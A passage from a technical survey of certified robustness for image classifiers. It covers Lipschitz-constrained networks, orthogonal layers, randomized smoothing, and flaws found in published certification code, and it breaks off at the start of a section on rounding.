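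They attacked each model with changes of up to 8/255 per value. One attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), took 20 steps along the gradient, averaging ten gradients per step to reduce the effect of the noise. The other was the version of AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, made for randomized models. The last row of the table is for a convolutional network without scattering, which they trained on attacked images.

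| Model | Accuracy without attack | Under PGD | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattering, no noise | 76.4% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| Scattering, noise 0.1 | 56.3% | 20.7% | 39.8% |
| Scattering, noise 0.15 | 50.8% | 24.0% | 41.4% |
| Scattering, noise 0.2 | 46.1% | 24.8% | 39.9% |
| Scattering, noise 0.35 | 36.0% | 23.0% | 33.5% |
| Adversarial training | 58.1% | 31.5% | 26.2% |

Without noise, the scattering model lost almost all its accuracy. On a CIFAR-10 image, this attack has an L2 norm of at most 1.74, so nonexpansive features move by at most 1.74. The learned layers after them must be steep enough for that movement to change the label of almost every image.

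Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the lower of the two attack figures is the relevant one. For the noisy scattering models, that figure is at most about 25%, compared with 26% for adversarial training. Their higher accuracy of 41% under AutoAttack mainly reflects that AutoAttack was less effective than PGD against the noise. Su and Kempe's comparison with the macaque-inspired network is better supported, since that network reached only 9.5% under PGD.

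It is also unclear how much the wavelets contributed. A model with fixed random filters and noise of 0.35 had almost no accuracy under PGD, which suggests that noise alone isn't enough. But the two models are hard to compare, because the same noise was evidently much larger relative to the scattering features. It reduced the scattering model's accuracy on unattacked images from 76% to 36%, but the random-filter model's only from 69% to 65%.

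None of these results is a certificate, though Su and Kempe's design resembles randomized smoothing. That method classifies many noisy copies of an input, takes a majority vote and certifies a radius with high probability. Voting over noisy scattering features would also give a certificate, because a radius certified in the space of nonexpansive features holds for the image too, but the radius would be too small for this attack. With noise of 0.15 and 99% of the votes for one class, the standard formula gives 0.15 × 2.33, or about 0.35, well short of 1.74.

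More recent work uses scattering features to detect attacks by comparing them with a learned network's features, but this too is an empirical defense.

### Certified detection

Detection of attacks can come with a guarantee if it uses the margin. Suppose an attacker changes the predicted label of a correctly classified image with a perturbation of size at most $\varepsilon$. The altered image lies within $\varepsilon$ of an image with a different predicted label, so its certified radius cannot exceed $\varepsilon$. A system that returns a prediction only when the certified radius is above $\varepsilon$ therefore rejects every such attack.

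Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) develop this idea in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*. With a valid global constant, their guarantee covers all attacks within the budget. They report 100% certified detection on a 1-Lipschitz network for CIFAR-10. Global bounds for ordinary networks are too large to be useful, so they use a local estimate instead. On a standard CIFAR-10 classifier, their detectors rejected every attack in the tests, but the estimate was large enough for a formal guarantee in only 62% to 82% of cases.

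However, the system also rejects harmless images. At $\varepsilon=0.5$, one of the detectors rejected 93.6% of unaltered images for this classifier, and 32.2% after adversarial training had enlarged the margins.

### Certifying every pixel of a street scene

The same certificate works for tasks with many outputs. In semantic segmentation, a network assigns a class such as "road" or "pedestrian" to every pixel. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) presents networks with a known L2 Lipschitz constant $L$ for Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. Each pixel has its own scores and margin $m$, so each correctly classified pixel gets a certified radius of $m/(\sqrt2L)$.

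Taking each pixel separately is too pessimistic if the question is how many pixels an attacker can change at once. The Lipschitz constant limits the movement of all the scores together to $L\varepsilon$, so every pixel the attacker changes uses up part of this budget. Changing a pixel with certified radius $r_k$ requires its scores to move by at least $Lr_k$. Squared L2 distances add up over the pixels, so an attacker who changes a set of pixels must satisfy

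$$\sum_k r_k^2\le\varepsilon^2.$$

In the worst case, an attack changes the pixels with the smallest radii first, so Massena and colleagues sort the pixels by radius and add up the squared radii until the sum exceeds $\varepsilon^2$. Pixels that the network already misclassifies have radius 0, so they count as errors even without an attack.

For example, suppose that every pixel of a 1,024 × 1,024 image is correct with a certified radius of 0.1. A perturbation of size 1 exceeds that radius, so no individual pixel is guaranteed to stay correct, but at most $1/0.01=100$ of the roughly one million pixels can change at once, so at least 99.99% stay correct. By the same calculation, changing 1% of the pixels would take a perturbation of size at least 10.2.

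These figures are certificates if the network's Lipschitz constant is valid. They are conservative because the calculation assumes the attacker can move the scores in any direction within the budget, even though the network may not be able to produce every such movement.

The method adds little computation to running the network. Massena and colleagues certify a 1,024 × 1,024 image in less than 0.1 seconds, about 600 times faster than randomized smoothing with comparable certificates. They cite another smoothing method that took 1,204 seconds per image because it evaluated 153,600 noisy copies.

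## Networks built to have a known constant

A useful certificate requires a Lipschitz constant that is proved and small, but ordinary training doesn't keep the constant small or prove a bound on it. One solution is to build the network entirely from layers with constant at most 1. The whole network then has constant at most 1 by the composition rule, even if its inputs are unbounded. The certified radius is the margin divided by $\sqrt2$, so a single pass through the network gives both the prediction and its radius.

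Most of these networks are designed to have orthogonal weight matrices, which satisfy $W^\top W=I$. All singular values of such a matrix equal 1, so it preserves the length of every vector. The product of spectral norms overestimates the Lipschitz constant of ordinary networks because the directions that successive layers stretch most do not align. An orthogonal matrix stretches all directions equally, so the product is exact for a chain of orthogonal matrices.

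### Keeping a matrix orthogonal

Brau and colleagues distinguish three ways to impose the constraint: a penalty in the training loss, a formula inside the network, and an optimizer that only visits orthogonal matrices. A small example shows how they differ:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&-0.4\\0.8&0.3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The columns of $W$ are perpendicular and have lengths 1 and 0.5, which are also its singular values. The matrix is already 1-Lipschitz, but it halves any difference in the second input. Spectral normalization, a common technique that divides a matrix by its spectral norm, would leave $W$ unchanged. Ten such layers in a row could shrink a difference by a factor of 1,024, and the margin would shrink with it.

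#### A penalty

Parseval networks, which Moustapha Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, add a penalty to the training loss for each weight matrix:

$$\frac\beta2\,\|W^\top W-I\|_F^2,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. Brau and colleagues show that a gradient step of the right size on this penalty replaces $W$ with

$$W\Big(I+\tfrac12\big(I-W^\top W\big)\Big).$$

In the example, $W^\top W$ is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.25. The step therefore leaves the first column alone and multiplies the second by 1.375. Over four steps, the length of the second column grows from 0.5 to 0.688, 0.869, 0.975 and 0.999, and $W$ approaches

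$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&-0.8\\0.8&0.6\end{pmatrix},$$

the orthogonal matrix nearest to it. This iteration is known as Björck orthonormalization.

Training on the classification loss keeps moving the weight matrices away from orthogonality, and there is only time for a few corrective steps per update. The matrices end up close to orthogonal, but their norms are not guaranteed to be at most 1. If ten layers each have norm 1.05, the bound on the network's Lipschitz constant is 1.05^10, or about 1.63.

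#### A formula inside the network

A parameterization computes the weight matrix from a free matrix $\theta$ with a formula whose result is always orthogonal. Gradient descent then changes $\theta$ without any constraint. One such formula is the matrix exponential $\exp(\theta-\theta^\top)$. Taking the example matrix as $\theta$ gives

$$\theta-\theta^\top=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1.2\\1.2&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \exp(\theta-\theta^\top)=\begin{pmatrix}0.362&-0.932\\0.932&0.362\end{pmatrix},$$

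which is a rotation by 1.2 radians. The Cayley transform avoids the infinite series of the exponential. With $B=\theta-\theta^\top$, it computes $(I+\frac12B)(I-\frac12B)^{-1}$, which is the rotation with entries 8/17 and 15/17, or about 0.471 and 0.882. Luo and colleagues note that the Cayley transform cannot produce an orthogonal matrix with eigenvalue −1, which excludes every reflection.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, use reflections instead. Their layer computes

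$$I-2V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$$

from a free matrix $V$ with fewer columns than rows. For the single column $V=(1,2)^\top$, the result is the reflection with rows $(0.6,-0.8)$ and $(-0.8,-0.6)$. One such layer can't be a general rotation, but two reflections in a row can. The formula needs no iteration or truncated series, so there is no approximation error from stopping early.

The network has to evaluate these formulas, and differentiate through them, in every training step. After training, it can store the finished matrices.

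#### An optimizer that stays on the orthogonal matrices

The remaining method starts from an orthogonal matrix and turns it a little in each step. Let $G$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $W$, and $\alpha$ the learning rate. The update is

$$W\;\leftarrow\;W\exp(-\alpha A),\qquad A=\tfrac12\big(W^\top G-G^\top W\big).$$

The exponential is orthogonal because $A^\top=-A$, so the new $W$ is orthogonal too.

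Suppose $W$ is the matrix $Q$ above, the loss equals its top-left entry, and $\alpha=0.05$. An ordinary gradient step lowers that entry from 0.6 to 0.55 and leaves the others alone. The resulting matrix has norm 1.01. In the orthogonal update, $A$ has entries $\pm0.4$ off the diagonal, so $W$ turns by 0.02 radians:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.6&-0.8\\0.8&0.6\end{pmatrix}\;\to\;\begin{pmatrix}0.584&-0.812\\0.812&0.584\end{pmatrix}.$$

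The top-left entry still falls, and the norm stays at 1.

Computing a matrix exponential for every layer in every step is slow. When the exponent $X=-\alpha A$ is small, as it tends to be with the small learning rates used for large models, *LipNeXt* approximates the exponential as $I+X+\frac12X^2$. In the example, this gives a matrix of norm 1.00000002 instead of 1. After 100,000 such steps the norm would be about 1.002, so the optimizer replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of every epoch (a pass through the training data).

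All of these methods assume exact arithmetic and correct code. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) shows that rounding can invalidate a certificate. In *Orthogonium*, Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) present a software library of 1-Lipschitz layers whose tests uncovered critical errors in existing implementations.

Constraining each layer separately is stricter than necessary, since a network can be 1-Lipschitz even if some of its layers are not. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) imposes LipSDP's condition on the whole network during training. The computation required for the main step grows with the cube of the number of activations, so for larger networks the paper uses separate conditions for each layer.

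### Convolutions, one frequency at a time

Making each weight matrix of a convolution orthogonal does not make the convolution orthogonal. For example, a one-channel filter that adds each value to the previous one has two weights, both 1. Each weight is an orthogonal 1 × 1 matrix, but the convolution doubles a constant signal.

The Fourier transform solves this problem. A convolution's constant is the largest norm among its gain matrices, one for each frequency, so the convolution is 1-Lipschitz exactly when all of these matrices have norm at most 1. Lai and colleagues apply their reflection formula at each frequency:

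1. They pad the image and the free filter $V$ with zeros and take the Fourier transform of both.
2. At each frequency, they compute the orthogonal matrix from the transformed $V$, using complex conjugates where the formula has transposes.
3. They multiply the image's channel values at that frequency by this matrix.
4. They transform the result back and cut off the padding.

The result is a real-valued image. Multiplying Fourier transforms treats the left and right edges of an image as neighbors, and the padding limits the effect of this wraparound. The finished filter would be as large as the image, so the network multiplies in the frequency domain even after training, which requires two Fourier transforms per layer.

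Brau and colleagues know of no comparable method for the orthogonal optimizer, one that would update a small convolution filter directly while keeping the convolution 1-Lipschitz.

### Why ReLU loses gradient norm

In a 1-Lipschitz network, a large margin requires scores that change as fast as the constraint allows. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) proved in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* that a ReLU network can't meet this requirement and remain nonlinear. Their theorem covers networks with one output whose weight matrices have norm at most 1 and whose activations act on single values, never decrease and are nonexpansive. If the gradient of such a network has norm 1 almost everywhere, the network is linear.

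A ReLU that is off passes on no gradient, and later layers cannot make up for the loss because they are nonexpansive. The gradient norm stays at 1 only if every unit that affects the output stays on, and a ReLU that stays on is linear. The absolute value, for example, equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, but both weight matrices in this formula have norm $\sqrt2$. Dividing each matrix by $\sqrt2$ turns the output into $|x|/2$, which halves every margin.

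Anil and colleagues observed the same conflict in training. They limited networks for handwritten digits to a Lipschitz constant of 10. Networks with a sorting activation came close to this limit on the training images, while ReLU networks reached only about 8. In the worst case, about 10% of the ReLU units were on for every image.

#### Sorting

The GroupSort activation function divides a layer's values into groups and sorts each group. With groups of two, it is called MaxMin and turns a pair $(a,b)$ into $(\max(a,b),\min(a,b))$. Sorting only reorders the values, so its Jacobian is a permutation matrix, which preserves the gradient's norm.

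A network with MaxMin activations and layers of norm 1 can represent the absolute value exactly. The first layer maps $x$ to $(x,-x)/\sqrt2$, MaxMin sorts this pair into $(|x|,-|x|)/\sqrt2$, and the last layer, with weights $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, returns $|x|$.

Anil and colleagues compared activations by training networks to approximate cones of slope 1 in many dimensions, where a perfect result scores 1. With 128 inputs and three layers, ReLU networks scored 0.51 and MaxMin networks 0.87. With 512 inputs, they scored 0.46 and 0.72. Networks that sorted all of a layer's values together scored 1.00 in both cases, although the researchers often found them harder to train.

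#### Residual layers

ReLU works better in a residual layer, which adds a correction to its own input. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, study layers of the form

$$x\;\mapsto\;x-\tau W^\top\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx+b),\qquad 0\le\tau\le\frac{2}{\|W\|^2}.$$

This layer's Jacobian is the identity minus a symmetric matrix, and the limit on $\tau$ keeps that matrix's eigenvalues between 0 and 2. The layer is therefore nonexpansive, for the same reason as the attention layer of Furuya and colleagues.

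With $W=1$, $b=0$ and $\tau=2$, the layer computes $x-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=-|x|$, whose slope again has magnitude 1 everywhere except at zero. With the row $W=(-1,1)/\sqrt2$ instead, it maps a pair of numbers to their maximum and minimum, as MaxMin does.

### What the approximation theorems prove

A 1-Lipschitz network cannot approximate $x^2$ on the interval from −10 to 10, where the slope reaches 20. It can approximate $x^2/20$, and dividing all of a classifier's scores by the same positive number doesn't change its prediction. The question is therefore whether these networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function.

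Anil and colleagues answer it with a version of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem. Take a family of 1-Lipschitz functions on a compact set, and suppose that it has two properties:

- If $f$ and $g$ belong to the family, so do $\max(f,g)$ and $\min(f,g)$.
- For any two points and any two values no farther apart than the points, some function in the family takes those values at those points.

The family can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with one output, to any accuracy, over the whole set, because sorting provides the maximum and minimum, and linear functions provide the required values at two points.

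The input set has to be bounded because a network with piecewise linear activations has only finitely many linear pieces. It can approximate a sine wave closely on any bounded interval, but not on the whole real line.

The theorem for GroupSort covers functions that are 1-Lipschitz in the L2 norm, but it constrains most of the weight matrices in the sup norm. Anil and colleagues left open whether it holds with spectral norms, which most L2-certified networks use. Their proof runs two networks side by side by stacking the networks' first matrices, and stacking two matrices of spectral norm 1 can produce one of spectral norm $\sqrt2$, above the limit of 1.

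Murari and colleagues proved two theorems for residual ReLU networks. The first allows unlimited width and depth but puts no explicit limit on the first matrix. It assumes instead that the network as a whole is 1-Lipschitz, which is hard to enforce in training. The second gives explicit limits for every matrix and needs only $d+3$ units per layer for $d$ inputs, though the depth is still unlimited.

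Both theorems cover only networks with a single output, which is enough to separate two classes. When Murari and colleagues extended the result to several outputs, they could no longer guarantee that the approximating networks are 1-Lipschitz. Brau and colleagues regard the general case as open.

For two classes that never overlap, the signed distance to the boundary is a 1-Lipschitz function that classifies every image correctly. The constraint therefore does not force accuracy to be low. But the theorems do not give the required network size or guarantee that training will find the right weights.

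### Training for large margins

A 1-Lipschitz network can't enlarge its margins by scaling up its scores, so it needs a training loss that favors large margins. During training, Tsuzuku and colleagues added $\sqrt2\,L\varepsilon$ to the score of every wrong class, where $\varepsilon$ is the desired radius and $L$ is the current bound on the network's constant. An image then counts as misclassified in the loss unless its certified radius exceeds $\varepsilon$, and training can reduce the loss by raising the margin or by lowering $L$. Their large-margin network had a median certified radius of 1.02.

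For example, let $L=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, so the offset is 0.71. An image with scores of 1.0 for the correct class and 0.6 for the runner-up has a margin of 0.4 and a certified radius of 0.28. Adding the offset raises the runner-up's score to 1.31, which is higher than the correct class's score.

Later methods refine this idea. GloRo (2021) adds an extra class whose score is the runner-up's score plus the offset, so an image has the desired radius exactly when the extra class does not score highest. EMMA (2023) adjusts the offset separately for each wrong class and each image. Many losses also divide the scores by a temperature before the softmax. According to Brau and colleagues, a higher temperature improves certified robust accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images).

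Margins cannot all grow without limit. Functions with a small Lipschitz constant have little capacity to fit arbitrary labels, and Lai and colleagues proved that when a class of functions has little such capacity, its margin loss on the training data can't fall far below its error rate on new data. A loss that rewards ever larger margins therefore uses capacity on images whose margins are already large enough. The logit annealing loss they propose multiplies the usual cross-entropy by $(1-p)^\beta$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class after the offset and temperature. This factor is close to zero for images with a large margin.

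On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, the median certified radius was 0.258 with ordinary cross-entropy, 0.275 with an added reward for large margins, and 0.284 with the new logit annealing loss. On ImageNet, the new loss raised certified robust accuracy at radius 36/255 from 35.3% to 36.6%. Changing how the network shrinks its images and then using the new reflection layers each added another half a percentage point.

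### Generated training data

Training on images from generative models has raised certified accuracy more than most changes to the layers have. Lai and colleagues tested seven kinds of convolutional layer in nearly the same architecture on CIFAR-10, all with generated data. Certified accuracy at radius 36/255 varied only from 76.4% to 78.3%. Adding four million generated images to the 50,000 real ones raised the certified accuracy of their network, BRONet, from 70.6% to 78.3% at this radius and from 42.5% to 54.5% at radius 108/255.

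These gains are small for the amount of data. Brau and colleagues cite an experiment by Bernd Prach and Christoph Lampert in which each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5% to certified robust accuracy. Four million extra images are more than six doublings, so BRONet gained between one and two points per doubling. The networks and training methods differ, which may explain some of the gap, but generated images may also help less than real ones.

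Extra data also makes larger models worthwhile. Without it, scaling up LipNeXt on the smaller datasets eventually reduced certified robust accuracy even as clean accuracy improved, which is a form of overfitting.

### LipNeXt's layer

LipNeXt combines the orthogonal optimizer with a replacement for convolution. Its input is an image with $C$ channels, and each layer takes these steps:

1. Add a learned number to all channels at each position. This number tells the network where in the image it is.
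2. Multiply the $C$ values at every position by an orthogonal matrix $R$.
3. Shift one sixteenth of the channels by one pixel to the left, and equal shares to the right, up and down. Pixels that leave the image reappear on the opposite side. The remaining three quarters of the channels stay in place.
4. Multiply by $R^\top$, which undoes step 2 apart from the shifts.
5. Multiply by another orthogonal matrix $M$ and add an offset.
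6. Take the absolute value of the first three quarters of the channels, and leave the rest unchanged.

The layer is 1-Lipschitz because orthogonal matrices and shifts preserve the distance between two inputs, and the absolute value never increases it. The absolute value has slope 1 or −1 except at zero, so the gradient keeps its norm. Anil and colleagues' theorem does not apply because the absolute value is not monotonic.

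After the last layer, the network takes the L2 norm of each channel over all positions and passes these norms to a classifier. Taking the norms is also nonexpansive.

Only the shifts move information between positions. Without them, certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 53.6%. Shifting every channel also lowered it, to 67.4%, perhaps because no channel then keeps its original position.

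*LipNeXt* justifies the shifts with a theorem: a single-channel filter with wraparound preserves the norm only if it has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. The paper omits a condition that the theorem needs, since on a ring of three pixels, the filter with weights −1/3, 2/3 and 2/3 also preserves the norm. The theorem holds for 3 × 3 filters on images at least five pixels wide and high, which covers the usual cases.

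### Current results

LipNeXt, published in January 2026, appears to have the best results of any 1-Lipschitz network at the usual L2 radii. The table compares it with BRONet, from 2025. Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes. The last four columns give certified robust accuracy in percent, for pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Dataset | Model | Parameters | Generated data | Clean accuracy | Radius 36/255 | Radius 72/255 | Radius 108/255 | Radius 1 |
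|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68M | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 | |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256M | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 | |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68M | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 | |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 512M | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 | |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68M | no | 54.3 | 40.2 | 29.1 | 20.3 | |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 256M | no | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 | |
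| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68M | yes | 61.6 | 49.1 | 37.7 | 27.2 | |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 512M | yes | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 | |
| Tiny-ImageNet | BRONet | 75M | no | 41.2 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 12.1 | |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | 256M | no | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 | |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86M | no | 49.3 | 37.6 | 27.9 | 19.6 | |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86M | yes | 52.3 | 40.7 | 30.3 | 21.6 | |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2B | no | 57.0 | 41.2 | | | |
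| ImageNet | LipNeXt, trained for radius 1 | 2B | no | 41.0 | | | | 22.4 |

LipNeXt's lead comes only partly from its size. A version with 64 million parameters, slightly fewer than BRONet, reached 71.2% on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 and 45.9% at 108/255 without generated data. On ImageNet, LipNeXt has 23 times as many parameters as BRONet but beats the BRONet version trained with generated images by only half a point at radius 36/255.

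Larger versions of LipNeXt performed better in tests on 400 ImageNet classes. With 32 layers, increasing the number of channels from 1,024 to 4,096 raised certified robust accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding layers helped up to a depth of 64 layers but not beyond.

The radii are small. A perturbation of size 36/255 can change one color value of one pixel by 36 gray levels. Spread evenly, it changes each value by 0.65 gray levels in a CIFAR-10 image and by less than 0.1 in a 224 × 224 color image.

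### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing classifies an image by majority vote over copies with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. The noise and a bounded output together give the smoothed function a finite Lipschitz constant. The network can have any architecture, including a transformer with ordinary attention.

Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the network chooses a given class when Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to $x$. A small change in $x$ leaves the distribution of noisy copies largely the same. Each copy contributes at most 1 to the average, so $p$ can only change slowly. Its slope is at most $1/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$, or about $0.4/\sigma$. If the network's output were unbounded, a few copies could change the average by any amount, and there would be no such limit.

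Brau and colleagues describe a sharper form of this bound. If $\Psi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable, then $\Psi^{-1}(p(x))$ has Lipschitz constant at most $1/\sigma$, whatever the network. The certified radius is

$$\frac\sigma2\Big(\Psi^{-1}(p_A)-\Psi^{-1}(p_B)\Big),$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities of the two leading classes. When the network has only two classes and a flat decision boundary, this radius is exactly the distance to the boundary.

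Randomized smoothing estimates these probabilities by sampling, because no formula gives them for a real network. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses 10,000 noisy copies of each image and allows a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. On ImageNet, each copy passes through a 552-million-parameter model that removes the noise and then through a 305-million-parameter classifier, whereas a 1-Lipschitz network needs one pass per image.

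Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 copies are assigned to the same class, this only shows that $p_A$ is at least $0.001^{1/10{,}000}$, or about 0.9993, so the radius can't exceed about $3.2\,\sigma$. Using 100,000 copies raises this limit to just $3.8\,\sigma$. More noise gives larger radii but makes the images harder to classify.

Smoothing nevertheless has much better results on ImageNet. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used a denoiser and classifier of this kind to certify 71% of test images at radius 0.5. Those certificates also hold at the smaller radius of 36/255, where LipNeXt certifies 41.2%. The comparison favors smoothing somewhat, because its classifier was trained on additional images. *LipNeXt* also notes that most smoothing studies test at most 1,000 images because certification takes so much computation.

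More recent work improves accuracy and speed. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier on the denoiser's hardest errors and certifies 92.0% of handwritten digits at radius 1.25, up from 89.8%. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a linear approximation of the network and reports certification nearly ten times as fast. Its accuracy figures are for L1 radii, which cover fewer perturbations than L2 radii of the same size, so they can't be compared with the table.

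### The price in clean accuracy

The change in clean accuracy depends on the dataset and the radius. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), a Lipschitz penalty raised accuracy by 0.12 points on handwritten digits but lowered it by 2.66 points on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, training LipNeXt for radius 1 instead of 36/255 reduced its clean accuracy from 57% to 41%.

Accepting the loss of accuracy is easiest to justify where attacks are likely and decisions must be fast. The certificate is deterministic, needs no sampling, and covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. The method also competes well with other deterministic certificates. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls Lipschitz-based methods the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" on CIFAR-10 for sup-norm perturbations of up to 8/255. Better training may reduce the loss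 of accuracy further, since a 1-Lipschitz function can in principle separate classes that don't overlap.

A network with a known constant mislabels more ordinary images, and attacks may be too rare to make up for this. For a rough estimate, suppose an ordinary classifier labels 97% of CIFAR-10 images correctly but fails on every attacked image. LipNeXt, trained with generated data, labels 92.7% correctly without an attack and at least 81.7% under any attack of size up to 36/255. It therefore makes fewer errors overall if more than about 5% of the images are attacked. For ImageNet, if the ordinary classifier's accuracy is 85%, the threshold is about 40%. It is higher still if LipNeXt is compared with a network that resists some attacks without a proof.

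## How a certificate can be wrong

A margin certificate is guaranteed to be correct only if the Lipschitz constant in the formula is no smaller than the true one and holds over the whole range of perturbations, the computer calculates exactly, and the inputs have the stated units and lie in the stated set. If any of these conditions fails, an attack may change a certified prediction.

Attacks can expose some of these errors, because a certificate is wrong if the certified robust accuracy is higher than the accuracy under attack. An attack that exposes no error doesn't prove that the certificate is correct, so each assumption also needs its own check.

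### A constant that is too small

Many programs compute a layer's spectral norm by power iteration. They start from a random vector $v$ and repeatedly replace it with $W^\top Wv$, which turns $v$ toward the direction that $W$ stretches most. The estimate of the norm is $\|Wv\|/\|v\|$. Since $W$ stretches no vector by more than $\|W\|$, the estimate is never too high and is usually too low.

Take the matrix with 3 and 2 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, whose spectral norm is 3, and start from $v=(1,4)$:

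| Steps | $v$ | Estimate | Excess in the certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 4) | 2.07 | 45% |
| 1 | (9, 16) | 2.28 | 32% |
| 2 | (81, 64) | 2.66 | 13% |
| 3 | (729, 256) | 2.91 | 3% |

The certificate divides by the Lipschitz constant, so underestimating the constant makes the radius too large. These errors multiply across layers. If ten layers each have the 3% error of the last row, the radius is 37% too large. With an unlucky start at $(0,1)$, the estimate would stay at 2 forever.

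Gram iteration approaches the norm from above. It works on the matrix itself, starting from $A_0=W$ and computing $A_{k+1}=A_k^\top A_k$. Each step squares the spectral norm, and the spectral norm never exceeds the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Therefore

$$\|W\|\le\|A_k\|_F^{1/2^k}\quad\text{for every } k.$$

For the same matrix, the bounds after 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps are 3.61, 3.14, 3.014 and 3.0003. A program can stop at any step and still have a valid constant. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2023) reports a test in which the method converged to numerical accuracy in fewer than 12 steps, while power iteration had not converged after 2,000.

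After ten steps of repeated squaring, the largest entry in the example would be $3^{1024}$, too large for standard 64-bit arithmetic. Programs therefore divide each matrix by its Frobenius norm and multiply these factors back in at the end. Without that last step, the result is no longer an upper bound.

A certificate can also be wrong because it uses the wrong norm for a convolution. Delattre and colleagues note that a common form of spectral normalization arranges the filter's weights in a matrix and uses that matrix's norm in place of the convolution's. For the filter that adds each value to the previous one, the matrix is $(1,1)$, with norm $\sqrt2$, but the convolution's Lipschitz constant is 2. They instead apply Gram iteration to the gain matrix at each frequency and take the largest result. Their method assumes that the image wraps around at its edges, but *Spectral Norm of Convolutional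 Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (2024) also covers images padded with zeros.

### Flaws in the GloRo code

Even a correct formula can be implemented incorrectly. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found three flaws that an attacker could exploit in the published code for GloRo, the training method that adds an extra class for uncertified images.

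One error was in the power iteration. After each step, the code rescaled the vector to length 1, but first added $10^{-9}$ to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. For a layer with a single weight of $10^{-5}$, the vector's length before rescaling is $10^{-10}$. The added number is ten times larger, so the rescaled vector has length of about 0.09 instead of 1. The code's estimate of this layer's Lipschitz constant was 6% too low.

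Tobler and colleagues made the error much larger by training an ordinary MNIST network, then repeatedly halving the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubling those in its last layer. These changes cancel, so the network's behavior and the product of its true norms stay nearly the same. But the halved weights eventually became so small that the code computed a tiny Lipschitz constant and reported a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% at radius 1.58. Attacks within that radius changed the predictions for 8,682 of the certified images, so the true robust accuracy on the 10,000 test images was at most 13.2%.

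The code also handled ties incorrectly. To find the runner-up, it discarded every class whose score equaled the highest, when it should have discarded only the winner. If all scores were equal, no runner-up remained and the code certified the image at every radius. Such an image lies on a decision boundary, so its true radius is 0. Tobler and colleagues used gradient descent to find inputs of this kind for three image classifiers.

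The remaining flaw came from rounding. For a network with weights of about $10^{-38}$, the code computed a Lipschitz constant of 0 and again certified every radius.

### A formally verified certifier

Tobler and colleagues then wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks whether code meets a mathematical specification. The program bounds each layer's norm by Gram iteration. It then combines these bounds into a separate constant for each pair of classes, as Tsuzuku and colleagues do, and compares each score gap with the corresponding constant times $\varepsilon$.

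The program computes with exact fractions. To keep them manageable, it truncates matrix entries to 16 decimal places, bounds the norm of the part it removed, and adds that bound to the result. For square roots it uses Heron's method, whose estimates stay above the true root.

The verified guarantee is that if the program certifies a list of scores at radius $\varepsilon$, no input within $\varepsilon$ of the original has a different predicted class. The proof assumes a few standard facts, including the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the two properties of matrix norms behind Gram iteration. It also assumes that the network itself computes exactly.

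Computing the constants took 17 minutes for an MNIST network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network, whose input is about four times as large. Each prediction then took about 8 milliseconds to certify. Certified robust accuracy was 0.01 points lower than with the GloRo code on the same MNIST network, and 0.22 points lower on the same CIFAR-10 network. The program covers only fully connected ReLU networks without offsets, and the CIFAR-10 network labeled 57.7% of images correctly. Tobler and colleagues consider the GloRo code good enough for training but recommend a verified program for certifying the trained network in safety-critical uses.

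### Rounding

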